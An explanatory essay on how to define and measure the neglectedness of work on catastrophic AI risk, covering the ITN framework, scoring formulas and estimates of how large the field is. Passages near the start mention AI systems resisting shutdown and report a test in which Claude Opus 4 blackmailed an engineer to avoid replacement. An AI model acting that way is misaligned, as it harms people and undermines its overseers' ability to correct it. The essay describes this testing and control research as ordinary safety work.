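# Defining and measuring neglectedness for work on catastrophic AI risk

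## Why people ask how neglected a problem is

Neglectedness measures how few resources already go to a problem. People who want to do good with their money or careers consider it because they expect an extra dollar or year of work to achieve more on a problem that has received little of either. Together with importance and tractability, it makes up the ITN framework for comparing problems, which grew out of American philanthropy in the early 2010s. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, adopted the framework soon afterwards and used it to argue that far more people should work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. It has said for about ten years that very few people do, but the number has grown a great deal in that time, so a figure is hard to interpret without its date.

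### Catastrophic AI risk and the work on it

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes deaths or loss of human control on a very large scale. People might misuse AI. Someone might use it to design a biological weapon, or a ruler with an automated army might no longer need the loyalty of soldiers. AI systems might also behave in ways their developers did not intend. Developers feed data through a network of trillions of adjustable numbers and nudge those numbers whenever the output looks good, rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. This rewards the appearance of good behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* points out that a system that always tells the truth can earn the same reward in training as one that tells the truth only when it might get caught. A capable system with the wrong aims would have reason to resist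 shutdown and gather resources, since both help with almost any aim.

In 2023 hundreds of AI scientists and the chief executives of the three leading AI companies signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. But some people in the industry think the problem doesn't need a dedicated effort, because they expect developers to solve it in the normal course of building products. If they are right, a count of safety researchers leaves out much of the useful work.

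Technical alignment research aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend and to detect when they do not. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, such as Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, study how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour, in the hope of telling when it is lying. Other researchers test models from the outside. Anthropic's staff gave their model Claude Opus 4 access to emails which revealed that a newer model would soon replace it and implied that the engineer in charge was having an affair. In most runs the model used the affair to blackmail the engineer. Testers invent such situations, run them many times and try to work out what caused the result, which researchers still dispute in this case.

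Governance work is the research, advocacy and public administration that shape the rules and institutions under which people build and use AI. For example, an adviser in a government department might contribute to reports for legislators and counsel officials on safety rules for the most advanced models. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* recommends government posts partly because carrying out a policy is often harder than thinking of one. It also warns that the risk of accidental harm is higher in these posts than on most other governance paths.

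A specialist in export controls on AI chips does rather different work. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369–22 to close a loophole that let companies use controlled chips remotely, and legislators voting on such matters need someone who understands the hardware to explain it to them. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* describes this as a distinct career that mainly requires a quantitative background, especially in computer science or machine learning. Someone counting the people who work on catastrophic AI risk could reasonably include or exclude that specialist.

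The division between misalignment risks and strategic risks goes back at least to *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (Dewey, 2017). Misalignment risks depend on whether AI systems reliably do what people want, while strategic risks depend on how governments and other powerful actors respond to advanced AI. Daniel Dewey ran the AI risk programme at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, so the distinction came from a funder. Many published counts instead use the label "technical AI safety", which usually covers more than alignment research.

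### Where the framework came from

The framework began as a tool for deciding where to give money. GiveWell, an American organisation that looks for unusually cost-effective charities, had a project called GiveWell Labs to investigate causes outside its usual range. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (2012) reported that the project's main task in the preceding months had been "strategic cause selection", which meant deliberately comparing problems before comparing any charities. GiveWell suspected that the choice of cause explained most of the difference between philanthropists' results, and that philanthropists examined that choice less critically than anything else they did.

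The EA Forum's reference entry *ITN framework* dates Holden Karnofsky's three criteria to around 2013. In May 2014, GiveWell's *Narrowing down U.S. policy areas* applied them to American politics, calling them importance, tractability and crowdedness. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project that August and is now called Coefficient Giving. In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt formally defined the three factors so that their product is the good done per extra person or dollar. 80,000 Hours adopted this version and renamed two of the factors "scale" and "solvability".

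Importance is how much good solving the problem would do. Tractability is how easily more effort would make progress on it. 80,000 Hours first scored tractability by judgement and later based the score on the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already has.

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns, which 80,000 Hours' *Want to do good?* explains with the example of picking fruit. The first people to reach a tree take the fruit on the lowest branches. Those who come later have to climb, so they pick less and less in an hour. Charity can also have diminishing returns. Mass immunisation of children does an enormous amount of good, but according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, it is less likely to be a top opportunity for the next donor because governments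 and large foundations already pursue it vigorously.

A problem can also be neglected for a good reason. Very few institutes work directly on the causes of physical ageing, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that this is partly because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. Neglectedness is a good sign only when people have passed over a problem for bad reasons, such as that its victims cannot vote, live far away, or have not been born yet. Advocates of work on AI risk rely particularly on the last reason, since future generations would lose everything if humanity went extinct and have no say in the matter.

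Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that invented the framework, now uses it more loosely. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* gives importance significantly more weight than it had a decade ago and accepts that a cause need not be neglected if it is important enough. It still holds that the first dollars into a truly neglected field can go especially far, citing lead poisoning as an example. Lead kills more than 1.5 million people a year, yet philanthropists spent only about $10–15 million a year on it before Coefficient Giving opened a dedicated fund in 2024. The fund gave out $42 million in its first year. A donor still relying on the old figure a year later would have underestimated the field's funding by a factor of more than three because of this one funder.

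### Who relies on claims about AI

Fundraisers use neglectedness to persuade donors. ARM Fund's *Focus areas*, written for potential donors to AI risk work, says that at least tens of thousands of researchers advance AI capabilities, while fewer than a thousand work on safety and related policy. It presents training new researchers as a way to narrow the gap. Career advisers make a similar appeal. 80,000 Hours tells readers that anyone who switches careers now could be among the first 10,000 people to help humanity through the arrival of advanced AI.

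Grantmakers and research groups want more detail than a total provides. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned a quick survey of the field to find out where the next dollar or full-time equivalent (FTE, the hours of one full-time worker) would reduce risk the most. Dickens's *AI safety landscape and strategic gap* reviewed 34 areas of interest, identified 77 organisations, and singled out policy advocacy and communication as neglected.

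All of these people need to know the marginal value of resources, which is the good that one more unit would do. A graduate may have already decided to work on AI risk but still have to choose between a safety team at an AI company and a post with a regulator. A donor may have to choose between a research institute and an advocacy group. The claim that "AI safety is neglected" is too broad to help them, because it could be true of the whole field but false of the part they would join or fund. Even a correct count of resources doesn't settle the choice for an individual. 80,000 Hours itself advises that a very good fit with a less pressing problem can outweigh a poor fit with a more pressing one.

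Most of the well-known counts come from organisations that want the field to grow. For years, Open Philanthropy was both a major funder of AI safety and, as 80,000 Hours discloses, the largest donor to 80,000 Hours. This is a reason to check the method behind each count, though it does not make any of them wrong.

### How the early figures went out of date

80,000 Hours' *How and why to use your career to make artificial intelligence safer* (April 2016) put total funding for research on the risks of superintelligent machines at well under $10 million a year. The estimate that people remember is from the 2017 edition of 80,000 Hours' profile of the problem, in which Robert Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe. He expected global spending of $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015.

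These estimates directly informed advice about which problems to work on. Wiblin gave the problem 8 out of 12 for neglectedness, on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, and placed it in the top tier. By headcount, a field of about 100 full-time staff scores 8, and a field of 1,000 scores 6.

80,000 Hours used a different figure in 2019, less than $50 million a year, which people have often repeated as a figure for AI alone. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* quotes the original sentence, which covers "the field of AI safety or work specifically targeting global catastrophic biorisks" and doesn't show how much of the money was for AI.

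Both statements are now out of date. In January 2023, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the organisation's estimate from 300 FTE to 400. In February 2026, *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) referred to "a few thousand people" focused on the most important challenges from AI. The 2017 headcount is therefore too low by a factor of ten or more, although part of that gap comes from a wider definition of the work.

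The early figures may have been too low even when they were new. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* also quotes a tally by Seb Farquhar of $9.09 million, which left out people who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for reasons other than AI safety. The paper argues that the contribution of academics in these neighbouring areas is at least of the same order of magnitude as the dedicated field's, but it still judges the problem highly neglected for its importance.

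Anyone who wants a better figure has to make four choices, and the most basic is which resources to count. GiveWell noted in 2014 that an area may get a lot of attention, money from interest groups or philanthropy, and that it may have plenty of academic research but hardly any work at think tanks. Wiblin reported, for example, that AI safety in 2017 had a surplus of funding for technical research but a shortage of people able to do it, so the field had much more room for a mathematician than for another donor.

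Estimates of the field's size also depend on which work is counted. 80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people do research on alignment and control, while Qureshi's estimate of a few thousand covers a broader set of challenges. The two figures are compatible, but they would give a reader quite different impressions of how crowded the field is.

Estimates of neglectedness also depend on the period they cover. They can count the resources used in one year, all the past work that is still useful, or the effort likely to arrive before the problem reaches a crisis. These totals can differ widely because the field is growing so quickly.

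The remaining choice is what to compare the count with. Wiblin estimated that in 2017 the world spent over 100 times as much on speeding up AI as on making it safe, which implies that it spent more than $900 million on speeding up AI. 80,000 Hours now estimates that investment in more powerful AI is hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Safety spending would have had to grow more than a hundredfold since 2017 to keep the same proportion.

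## What exactly "neglected" means

People mean different things when they call work on AI risk neglected, so they can agree on every figure and still draw different conclusions. Some follow 80,000 Hours and mean only that few people or dollars go to the problem, which GiveWell called low crowdedness. A disease that 50 researchers study is less crowded than one that 5,000 study, however much harm each does.

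In everyday English, a neglected problem is one that gets less than it deserves. A government could spend billions of dollars a year on a problem and still neglect it in this sense, if the problem caused trillions in damage. Using the word this way requires some idea of how much the problem ought to get. The EA Forum post *Everything is neglected* calls the common uses of the word unhelpful and recommends comparing a cause with the other places where a donor could realistically give.

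A problem can also be neglected in the sense that most people care about it less than a particular donor does. In 80,000 Hours' *Neglectedness and impact* (2014), Paul Christiano concluded that someone who cares about an outcome K times as much as society does should expect about K times the usual return, by their own standards, from working towards it.

His argument starts from a society that spreads its money over many projects, each with diminishing returns, and keeps moving money to whatever looks best. Eventually a dollar buys the same amount of socially valued good everywhere. Suppose a donor cares ten times as much as society about animal suffering, and a sum of money could either prevent ten units of it or buy a basket of other goods that society values equally. To the donor, preventing one unit is worth the whole basket, so preventing all ten is worth ten baskets.

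This only works for projects that society almost finds worth doing. If a project is unfunded because it is useless, caring ten times as much about its aim does not help. The donor should also compare themselves with the marginal funder, the person who cares least about the problem but still gives something to it, rather than with the average citizen. The marginal funder may care nearly as much as the donor does. 80,000 Hours applies the argument to future generations, whose interests it thinks society dramatically undervalues.

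A donor ultimately wants to know whether there are good opportunities that nobody has taken. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, argued that crowdedness and differences in values matter only as proxies for this. He expects people to mostly use the proxies because they are easier to measure. But someone who has counted the researchers in a field still has to work out what the count implies about the opportunities left for the next one.

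That step is difficult because it depends on how much of the problem each level of resources would solve, and this relationship has a different scale and shape for each problem. Ten million dollars might use up the best opportunities in a small problem but only a small fraction of those in a large one. Some problems yield no benefit until they are completely solved. Oesterheld, quoted in a comment on *A cause can be too neglected*, adds that many interventions have increasing returns at first, as people learn, specialise and gain economies of scale. The sixth person to join a field might therefore achieve less than the 501st.

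Wiebe, in *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework*, would rather describe the amount of resources going to a problem as its "crowdedness" than call the problem "neglected". People hear "neglected" as "improperly ignored", which makes the advice to work on neglected problems circular, because it just tells them to work on whatever deserves more work. An uncrowded problem may have been overlooked, or people may have looked at it and found nothing they could do. "Neglected" is still the usual term, but counts of people and money measure only crowdedness.

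### The formula

80,000 Hours' formal version of the ITN framework multiplies three fractions. Write G for the good done, S for the percentage of the problem that gets solved, and P for the percentage by which resources grow:

good done per extra dollar = (G ÷ S) × (S ÷ P) × (P ÷ extra dollars)

The first fraction is scale, the second is solvability and the third is neglectedness. S is the denominator of scale and the numerator of solvability, so it cancels. P cancels between solvability and neglectedness in the same way. This leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is the marginal value a donor wants. Someone choosing a career can replace the dollar with a person.

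As a hypothetical example, suppose that eliminating a disease would save a million years of healthy life, or 10,000 years for each percentage point of the problem. The world spends $10 million a year on it, and raising that by 1% would solve another 0.05% of the problem. A gift of $100,000 is a 1% increase, so it saves 500 years of healthy life at $200 each. If the world spent $100 million a year and solvability were the same, the gift would be a 0.1% increase and would save 50 years at $2,000 each.

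Neglectedness is the easiest of the three fractions to calculate. Adding one dollar to R dollars is an increase of 1/R, so neglectedness is the reciprocal of what the problem already receives. But the example kept solvability fixed when spending rose tenfold, which is a substantial assumption.

### Logarithmic returns and the 1/R rule

Solvability stays fixed if returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. The share solved is then k·ln R, where ln is the natural logarithm and k is larger for easier problems. One more unit of resources adds

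k·ln(R + 1) − k·ln R = k·ln(1 + 1/R) ≈ k/R

and the approximation is very close unless R is tiny. A doubling adds k·ln 2, or about 0.69k, whatever R is. For example, if a doubling would solve 10% of a problem, k is about 0.144. The next person to join a field of 100 then solves about 0.14% of the problem, and the next to join a field of 1,000 solves about 0.014%. By this rule, someone who joins AI safety when it has 1,000 people should expect to achieve a tenth as much as someone who joined when it had 100, provided the problem itself has not changed.

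Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this pattern. A hypothetical research field has many separate questions, which would take anywhere from a month to a thousand years each to answer. There are about as many questions at each power of ten, and the harder ones are no more valuable on average. If researchers start with the easiest questions, those that take about ten years each will require ten times as much total work as those that take about one year each, for the same total benefit. So each tenfold increase in total effort adds roughly as much benefit as the previous tenfold increase, and each doubling adds roughly as much as the previous doubling.

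It doesn't seem to matter much whether researchers know which questions are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 equally valuable questions, each 5% harder than the last. Under logarithmic returns, the value of a unit of work should fall by a factor of 2 as total effort grows from 1,000 units to 2,000. When researchers in the model worked on every question at once, the value fell by a factor of 1.4. With 200 questions, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9.

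The rule can fail near the beginning and end of a field. Two comments on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* describe problems at the beginning. One commenter looked into funding adaptation to extreme heat but found no organisations working on it. The other calls logarithmic returns "an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption for people who know nothing about a problem's structure, and gives COVID vaccines as an exception. Doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could pay for distributing a vaccine to billions of people, whereas doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

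Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields in which one discovery matters far more than the rest, and alignment could be one of these. But he argues that even for a single problem, the expected benefit often grows roughly logarithmically if nobody knows how hard the problem is.

### If returns fall faster or more slowly

The value of the next unit may not fall exactly as 1/R. A more general rule is that it falls as R^(−α), where α = 1 gives logarithmic returns. The table compares two problems that differ only in their resources and shows how many times more the next unit achieves in the problem with fewer.

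| α | Smaller field has half the resources | Smaller field has a tenth of the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 |

The exponent depends on how rare the best opportunities are. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* derives this rule for funders who take the best opportunities first, if the room for spending shrinks as a power of the standard they set. A funder who insists on opportunities that are twice as good can spend half as much if α = 1, but only a quarter as much if α = 0.5. In the second case, lowering the standard a little makes room for a lot more money, so extra funding reduces the value of the next dollar only slowly.

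The post reports that Open Philanthropy used an exponent of 0.375 for GiveWell in 2021 but tends to assume logarithmic returns for grantmaking generally. At 0.375, having half the resources makes the next dollar only 1.3 times as valuable. If the right exponent for AI safety is between 0.375 and 1.5, a twofold difference in resources between two parts of the field makes the next dollar 1.3 to 2.8 times as valuable in the part with less. Two counts of the same field can differ by more than that just because the people counting drew its boundary in different places.

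### The scoring table

80,000 Hours converts the three factors into logarithmic scores, with two points for each factor of ten, so that readers can add them instead of multiplying. It scores neglectedness with this table:

| Direct annual spending | Full-time staff | Active supporters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $100,000 | At most 1 | Up to 1,000 | 12 |
| $1 million | 10 | 10,000 | 10 |
| $10 million | 100 | 100,000 | 8 |
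| $100 million | 1,000 | 1 million | 6 |
| $1 billion | 10,000 | 10 million | 4 |
| $10 billion | 100,000 | 100 million | 2 |
| $100 billion | 1 million | 1 billion | 0 |

"Direct" means that only work aimed at the problem is counted. 80,000 Hours accounts for other helpful work when it scores solvability. It also assumes every problem gets at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search has shown otherwise, so neglectedness scores above 10 should be rare.

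The scale suits very large differences. For example, 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion and on factory farming at under $100 million, a gap of about seven points. A twofold difference is worth only 0.6 points. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem beats another when their total scores differ by four or more, and regards a difference of three or less as a close call, so even a tenfold difference in resources is not enough to decide between two otherwise equal problems.

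Each row also implicitly equates one full-time worker with $100,000 a year or 1,000 active supporters. A field that spends $300,000 a year per worker will score about a point lower on money than on staff.

When the columns give different scores, 80,000 Hours uses the lowest, reasoning that most of the resources will be in that column. Its example is a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 full-time staff, which it scores at 4 rather than 6. This looks like a mistake, since $10 billion scores 2 in its own table.

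The rule makes sense if money and people can replace each other, but often they can't. A comment on *Against neglectedness*, a critique of the framework, suggests measuring effective resources as the square root of funding times the square root of talent. Suppose returns to effective resources are logarithmic, and write F for funding and T for the number of staff. The share solved is then

k·ln(√F × √T) = ½k·ln F + ½k·ln T

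One more worker adds k/2T regardless of funding, and one more dollar adds k/2F regardless of staffing. On this model, a jobseeker should therefore use the staff column and a donor should use the spending column, even when the other column has a lower score.

Wiebe raises a different objection to the scores, that a nearly empty field can outrank others on neglectedness alone. A problem that scores 0 for scale, 0 for solvability and 12 for neglectedness beats one that scores 4, 4 and 2, by 12 points to 10. According to 80,000 Hours' tables, doubling the $100,000 spent on the uncrowded problem would save about 0.01 years of healthy life, at $10 million per year. Doubling the $10 billion spent on the crowded one would save 100 years, at $100 million each. The uncrowded problem is ten times more cost-effective, as its higher score implies, but neither is worth working on.

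### Objections to the concept

How often people neglect problems for good reasons depends on how well funders choose. If all funders were well informed and had the same values, they would move money until the next dollar did equal good in every problem they funded. We could then learn nothing about the value of joining a field from its size, and the problems with no money would be the worst ones to fund.

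80,000 Hours replies that society is far from efficient at doing good, so neglectedness is still a good sign on balance. *Neglectedness is not enough* sets a strict condition for treating it as a good sign. Whatever keeps people away from a problem must be independent of how relevant and tractable the problem is, and it should also guide what newcomers do. Disregard for future generations can only partly explain why so few people work on AI risk, because an AI catastrophe would also kill people alive today, who have selfish reasons to want to prevent it.

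Another reason to prefer neglected problems, according to Feng, is that other people are unlikely to do the same work later. This is harder to claim for AI safety, which has grown quickly.

Some critics think the factor is redundant. *Against neglectedness* points out that the formula could include any quantity that cancels out, such as the number of dragons in *Game of Thrones*, and still give the good done per dollar. Grantmakers partly agree. Oehlsen (2024), in *Philanthropic cause prioritization*, explains that Open Philanthropy treats importance, neglectedness and tractability as proxies for cost-effectiveness, not as additional things to value, and uses them where a direct estimate would be too difficult or error-prone.

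The reply is that a direct estimate is often unavailable. Christiano notes that people have to choose which problems to investigate before investigating them, and that they build up resources for opportunities they can't yet see. A student beginning a doctorate in machine learning can find out roughly how many safety researchers there are, but cannot know what one will be able to achieve in five years. The answer will need updating, though. Wiebe suggests that AI risk might have offered the highest marginal value of any cause in 2013 and then lost some of that value when OpenAI brought new funding.

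*Against neglectedness* also objects that 80,000 Hours ignores how steeply returns fall. The 80,000 Hours profile of climate change listed the US government's spending of about $8 billion a year as an argument against working on the problem. But a large problem has more good opportunities to use up. Building a robust system of global governance involves vastly more work than eliminating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, so its returns should fall much more slowly. People also don't reliably take the best opportunities first. The post found only four charities that appeared to focus on factory farming in a list of 76 British animal charities. It treats factory farming as by far the most important near-term cause in the area, so money given to the other 72 has not used up the best opportunities.

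In the comments, an 80,000 Hours staff member replied to similar points from Oesterheld, agreeing that they probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change but did not think they reverse the order. The organisation's overall judgement already put the two closer together than a naive use of the framework would. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but it means readers cannot infer the size of the gap from the scores.

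Expected returns may diminish even on problems where only a complete solution is worth much. If any flaw in an AI system's aims would be fatal, for example, then 90% of a solution is worth little. *Against neglectedness* argues that every hour of work towards a full solution is then worth the same, which would be true if everyone knew how many hours it would take. Since nobody knows, each extra hour adds some chance of reaching the solution, and 80,000 Hours scores a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as a certain 10% reduction. Cotton-Barratt's argument about problems of unknown difficulty therefore applies to these problems.

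*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, defends the formula as an application of the chain rule from calculus, so it holds for any pattern of returns, including one that rises at first. This is correct, but all the difficulty then lies in estimating solvability, which the user has to do again at each level of resources.

### Leverage as a replacement

The problem is easiest to see when returns are linear, as when people are clearing a huge pile of rubbish and each worker removes the same amount no matter how many came before. In the 80,000 Hours formula, neglectedness falls as 1/R as the workforce R grows. Solvability rises in proportion to R, because doubling a bigger workforce removes more rubbish. The two changes cancel, so the formula gives the right final answer. But someone who looked only at the low neglectedness score would wrongly conclude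 that newcomers have less to contribute.

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, suggest dividing up the calculation differently. They write W₀ for all the work needed to solve the problem and X₀ for a complete solution, so X₀/W₀ is the average progress per unit of work. They use this average as the measure of tractability. In place of neglectedness they put leverage, which is the progress made by the next unit of work divided by the average:

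progress from the next unit = (X₀/W₀) × leverage

If a problem needs 10,000 researcher-years, the average researcher-year solves 0.01% of it. If the next one would solve 0.05%, leverage is 5. For the pile of rubbish, leverage is always 1. If returns are logarithmic from the first researcher-year to the last, leverage in the 10,000-year problem is about 11 after 100 researcher-years and about 1.1 after 1,000, when researchers have done a tenth of the work and solved three quarters of the problem.

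Leverage is closer than crowdedness to what Oesterheld thought mattered, because it directly measures whether better-than-average opportunities remain. As MacAskill and colleagues point out, high leverage does not imply that few people are working on the problem. A crowded field can have high leverage if the people in it have missed the best opportunities. But calculating leverage requires estimating how much work the whole problem will take. For alignment, nobody can confidently say whether that is 10,000 researcher-years or a million, whereas people can at least try to count the researchers.

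## Where the field begins and ends

Anyone counting the people who work on a problem first has to decide what the problem includes. 80,000 Hours advises readers to define a problem before scoring it. Someone scoring "global health", for example, has to choose which diseases and countries to cover. The choice matters because carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria reasonably looks more pressing than global health as a whole, because it is a particularly promising health problem. But comparing malaria with something as broad as climate change would be misleading. 80,000 Hours admits that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing just by defining it differently.

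A narrow problem also has fewer people working on it because it is smaller. Suppose 1,000 people work on a problem, and it is split into ten equally important parts with 100 people each. Each part scores 8 for neglectedness on 80,000 Hours' scale, whereas the whole scored 6. But solving one part does only a tenth as much good, so the score for scale falls by two points and the total stays the same. The part looks better than the whole only if someone combines the number of people working on the part with the importance of the whole. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends using the same definition of the problem to assess both scale and neglectedness. A fundraiser who says that human extinction is at stake and that only 20 people work on a particular research method is using two different definitions.

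### Three labels, three verdicts

The labels "AI safety", "preventing loss of control" and "interpretability" cover overlapping groups of researchers, but the work looks much more crowded under some labels than others. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva wanted to find out how much safety research deals with harm to Black people (almost none does), but the results also show how the field divides up.

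Of the 2,182 papers on AI safety, 761 were mainly about interpretability and only 16 were about control, scheming or deception, the topics closest to preventing loss of control. Control researchers look for ways to get useful work out of an AI system safely even if it is trying to subvert its overseers. If papers were a fair measure of resources, interpretability would score 0.9 points higher for neglectedness than AI safety as a whole, and preventing loss of control would score 4.3 points higher.

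Loss of control could no longer count as neglected if it were defined to include interpretability, since being able to tell when a model is lying would help to keep it under control. Adding the interpretability papers raises the total from 16 to 777. Interpretability is a method, so its importance depends on which problems it helps to solve.

Conference papers also exaggerate the gap, because safety researchers publish a lot outside conferences, and Silva excluded workshop papers and assigned each paper only one main topic. Only two of the papers from those six years were mainly about control. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), which includes blog posts, lists 22 outputs on control from one year. It estimates that control has 5–50 FTE, while reverse engineering, one branch of interpretability, has 100–200. By these estimates, reverse engineering is 2 to 40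 times as crowded as control.

Even "AI safety" has no settled meaning. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which collected 6,442 papers on safety and ethics, counts robustness and explainability research for all kinds of AI as safety. Silva counts only research on the dangers of highly capable systems. Silva used models to reclassify 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, and only 27% kept that label. Most of the rest were classified as reliability research or general machine learning. The narrower definition removes almost three quarters of the papers, a reduction that would change a neglectedness score by about one point on 80,000 Hours' scale.

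### Direct and indirect effort

Direct effort is work that people aim at a problem. Indirect effort is work they do for other reasons but that helps with the problem anyway. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress on preventing ageing probably comes from general biomedical research.

AI safety may also get a lot of indirect help. One person deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics had to develop other models to catch unusual or badly oriented images. Companies have a strong commercial reason to do this kind of work, and some of it might be useful for alignment.

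80,000 Hours accounts for indirect effort in the solvability score because it is hard to measure and even harder to adjust for usefulness. If other groups have already tried many of the promising approaches, doubling the direct effort will solve less of the problem.

Logarithmic returns make it possible to check this. Write D for direct effort and A for the amount of direct effort that would be as useful as all the indirect effort. The share of the problem solved is k·ln(D + A), so doubling D adds

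k·ln(2D + A) − k·ln(D + A) = k·ln(1 + D/(D + A))

The gain from doubling direct effort D is 0.69k if there is no indirect effort A, 0.41k if A equals D, and 0.10k if A is nine times D. In the last case, the neglectedness score is the same as if A were zero, but the correct solvability score is 1.7 points lower. The next person to join achieves a tenth as much as they would without the indirect effort, which should lower the total score by 2 points, so the correction is slightly too small. It would be almost exact if solvability were defined by a 1% increase in resources instead of a doubling.

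The method therefore works only if people actually lower solvability, which they could easily forget to do. 80,000 Hours' rules of thumb for scoring solvability cover whether proven or promising interventions exist and whether progress should be possible in theory, but not how much other people are already doing by accident. A long list of promising research directions would raise the score even if academics were already pursuing all of them. Anyone who quotes only a headcount, as fundraisers often do, makes no correction.

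80,000 Hours would also accept a count that includes indirect effort, weighted by usefulness, as long as the solvability score uses the same measure. Someone who adds indirect effort to the count and also lowers solvability because of it penalises the problem twice.

### Leech's estimate for academia

In 2020 Gavin Leech tried to estimate the indirect effort from universities. His model in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and multiplied this by the share of their work that was relevant to controlling very advanced systems:

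relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of academic AI work that improves capabilities, and S is the share on short-term safety, which means making existing systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety. As a hypothetical example, if C is 80%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%, the share relevant to long-term safety is (80% × 5% + 5%) × 10% = 0.9%, or the equivalent of 900 people out of 100,000. Leech then assumed that academic work was 80% less effective than work aimed at the problem, which would leave the equivalent of 180 people working directly on it.

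The dedicated field was small at the time. Leech found that 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, since late 2018, and he knew of 37 who were full-time. An annual review of research from 2019 covered about 110 researchers. He concluded that academia contributed on at least a similar scale, even without counting industry or any other academic discipline.

This conclusion holds even if only a small share of academic work is relevant. If academic work is discounted by 80%, the equivalent of 500 people doing relevant work in academia would match 100 dedicated researchers. That is about 0.5–0.6% of Leech's total. But SL multiplies both terms of the formula, so if making current systems safe teaches researchers nothing about much more advanced ones, the academic contribution is zero, however many academics there are. Leech had little confidence in the particular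 numbers.

Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, replied that alignment probably requires focused attention, so people working on something else will not help much with the core problems. He gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right and guessed that the dedicated field did around 70% of the work, weighted by value. He noticed that Leech had listed nine useful academic contributions from two decades but had judged two ideas from the dedicated field in 2019 alone to be more significant. This did not fit well with the claim that the two groups contributed similar amounts. Leech answered that the nine were just examples he happened to come across.

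Another commenter was unsure whether not knowing about catastrophic risk would make someone's research 10% or 98% less useful. At 98%, academia would need 5,000 people's worth of relevant work to match 100 dedicated researchers, or 5–6% of Leech's total, which is much harder to believe.

The disagreement makes a fairly small difference when ranking problems. If Shlegeris was right, academia multiplied the field's effective effort by about 1.4, which changes the neglectedness score by 0.3 points. If academia contributed as much as the rest of the field, it doubled the effort, which changes the score by 0.6 points. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours added that most problems get indirect help, so AI safety should move down the ranking only if it gets more than the others. He thought it probably did get more than climate change, in proportion to its size. Leech replied that safety researchers still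 need to know the absolute amount, because their plans depend on whether thousands of capable people are about to join them.

Academic interest has grown since then. By Silva's narrow definition, the ten conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Some of this growth may be indirect effort that has become direct. Silva classifies research on attacks against image-recognition models as reliability work but similar research on language models as safety, so an academic who switched from one to the other would have joined the field while using much the same skills.

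Leech put commercial AI research at about 10% of academic research by number of papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 438 academic papers on safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025, and 255 corporate ones, or 58% as many. The paper covers a few leading companies and universities, which probably exaggerates industry's role, but a model that leaves industry out would now miss a large part of the field.

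The growth has also been very uneven. The field as a whole grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, but agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, went from about six papers a year to about eight. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

### Work that could go on either side

The line between technical and governance work is also hard to draw. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "technical AI governance" for technical analysis and tools that help people govern AI, such as ways to verify where a chip is located or to check a company's claims about the data it used to train a model. The paper classes this work as governance, not safety or alignment research, because the work does not directly aim to make AI systems safer. But many of the open problems in the paper call for cryptographers, hardware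 engineers or machine learning researchers.

The right category for this work depends on what someone wants to know. It should count as governance for a donor asking whether regulators will have the tools they need, and as technical for a cryptographer asking how many people with similar skills are already in the field.

Sorting work by purpose does not always help, since the same work can have two purposes. Reuel and colleagues include machine unlearning, which removes dangerous knowledge from a trained model, among the open problems of technical AI governance. Arb Research lists it as technical safety and estimates that 10–50 full-time-equivalent workers do it. Counts of technical safety and governance work can also easily both miss the same work. Arb Research leaves out standards, technical policy and highly secure data centres, and a list of policy organisations would miss engineers who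 work on these at a company or in a computer science department.

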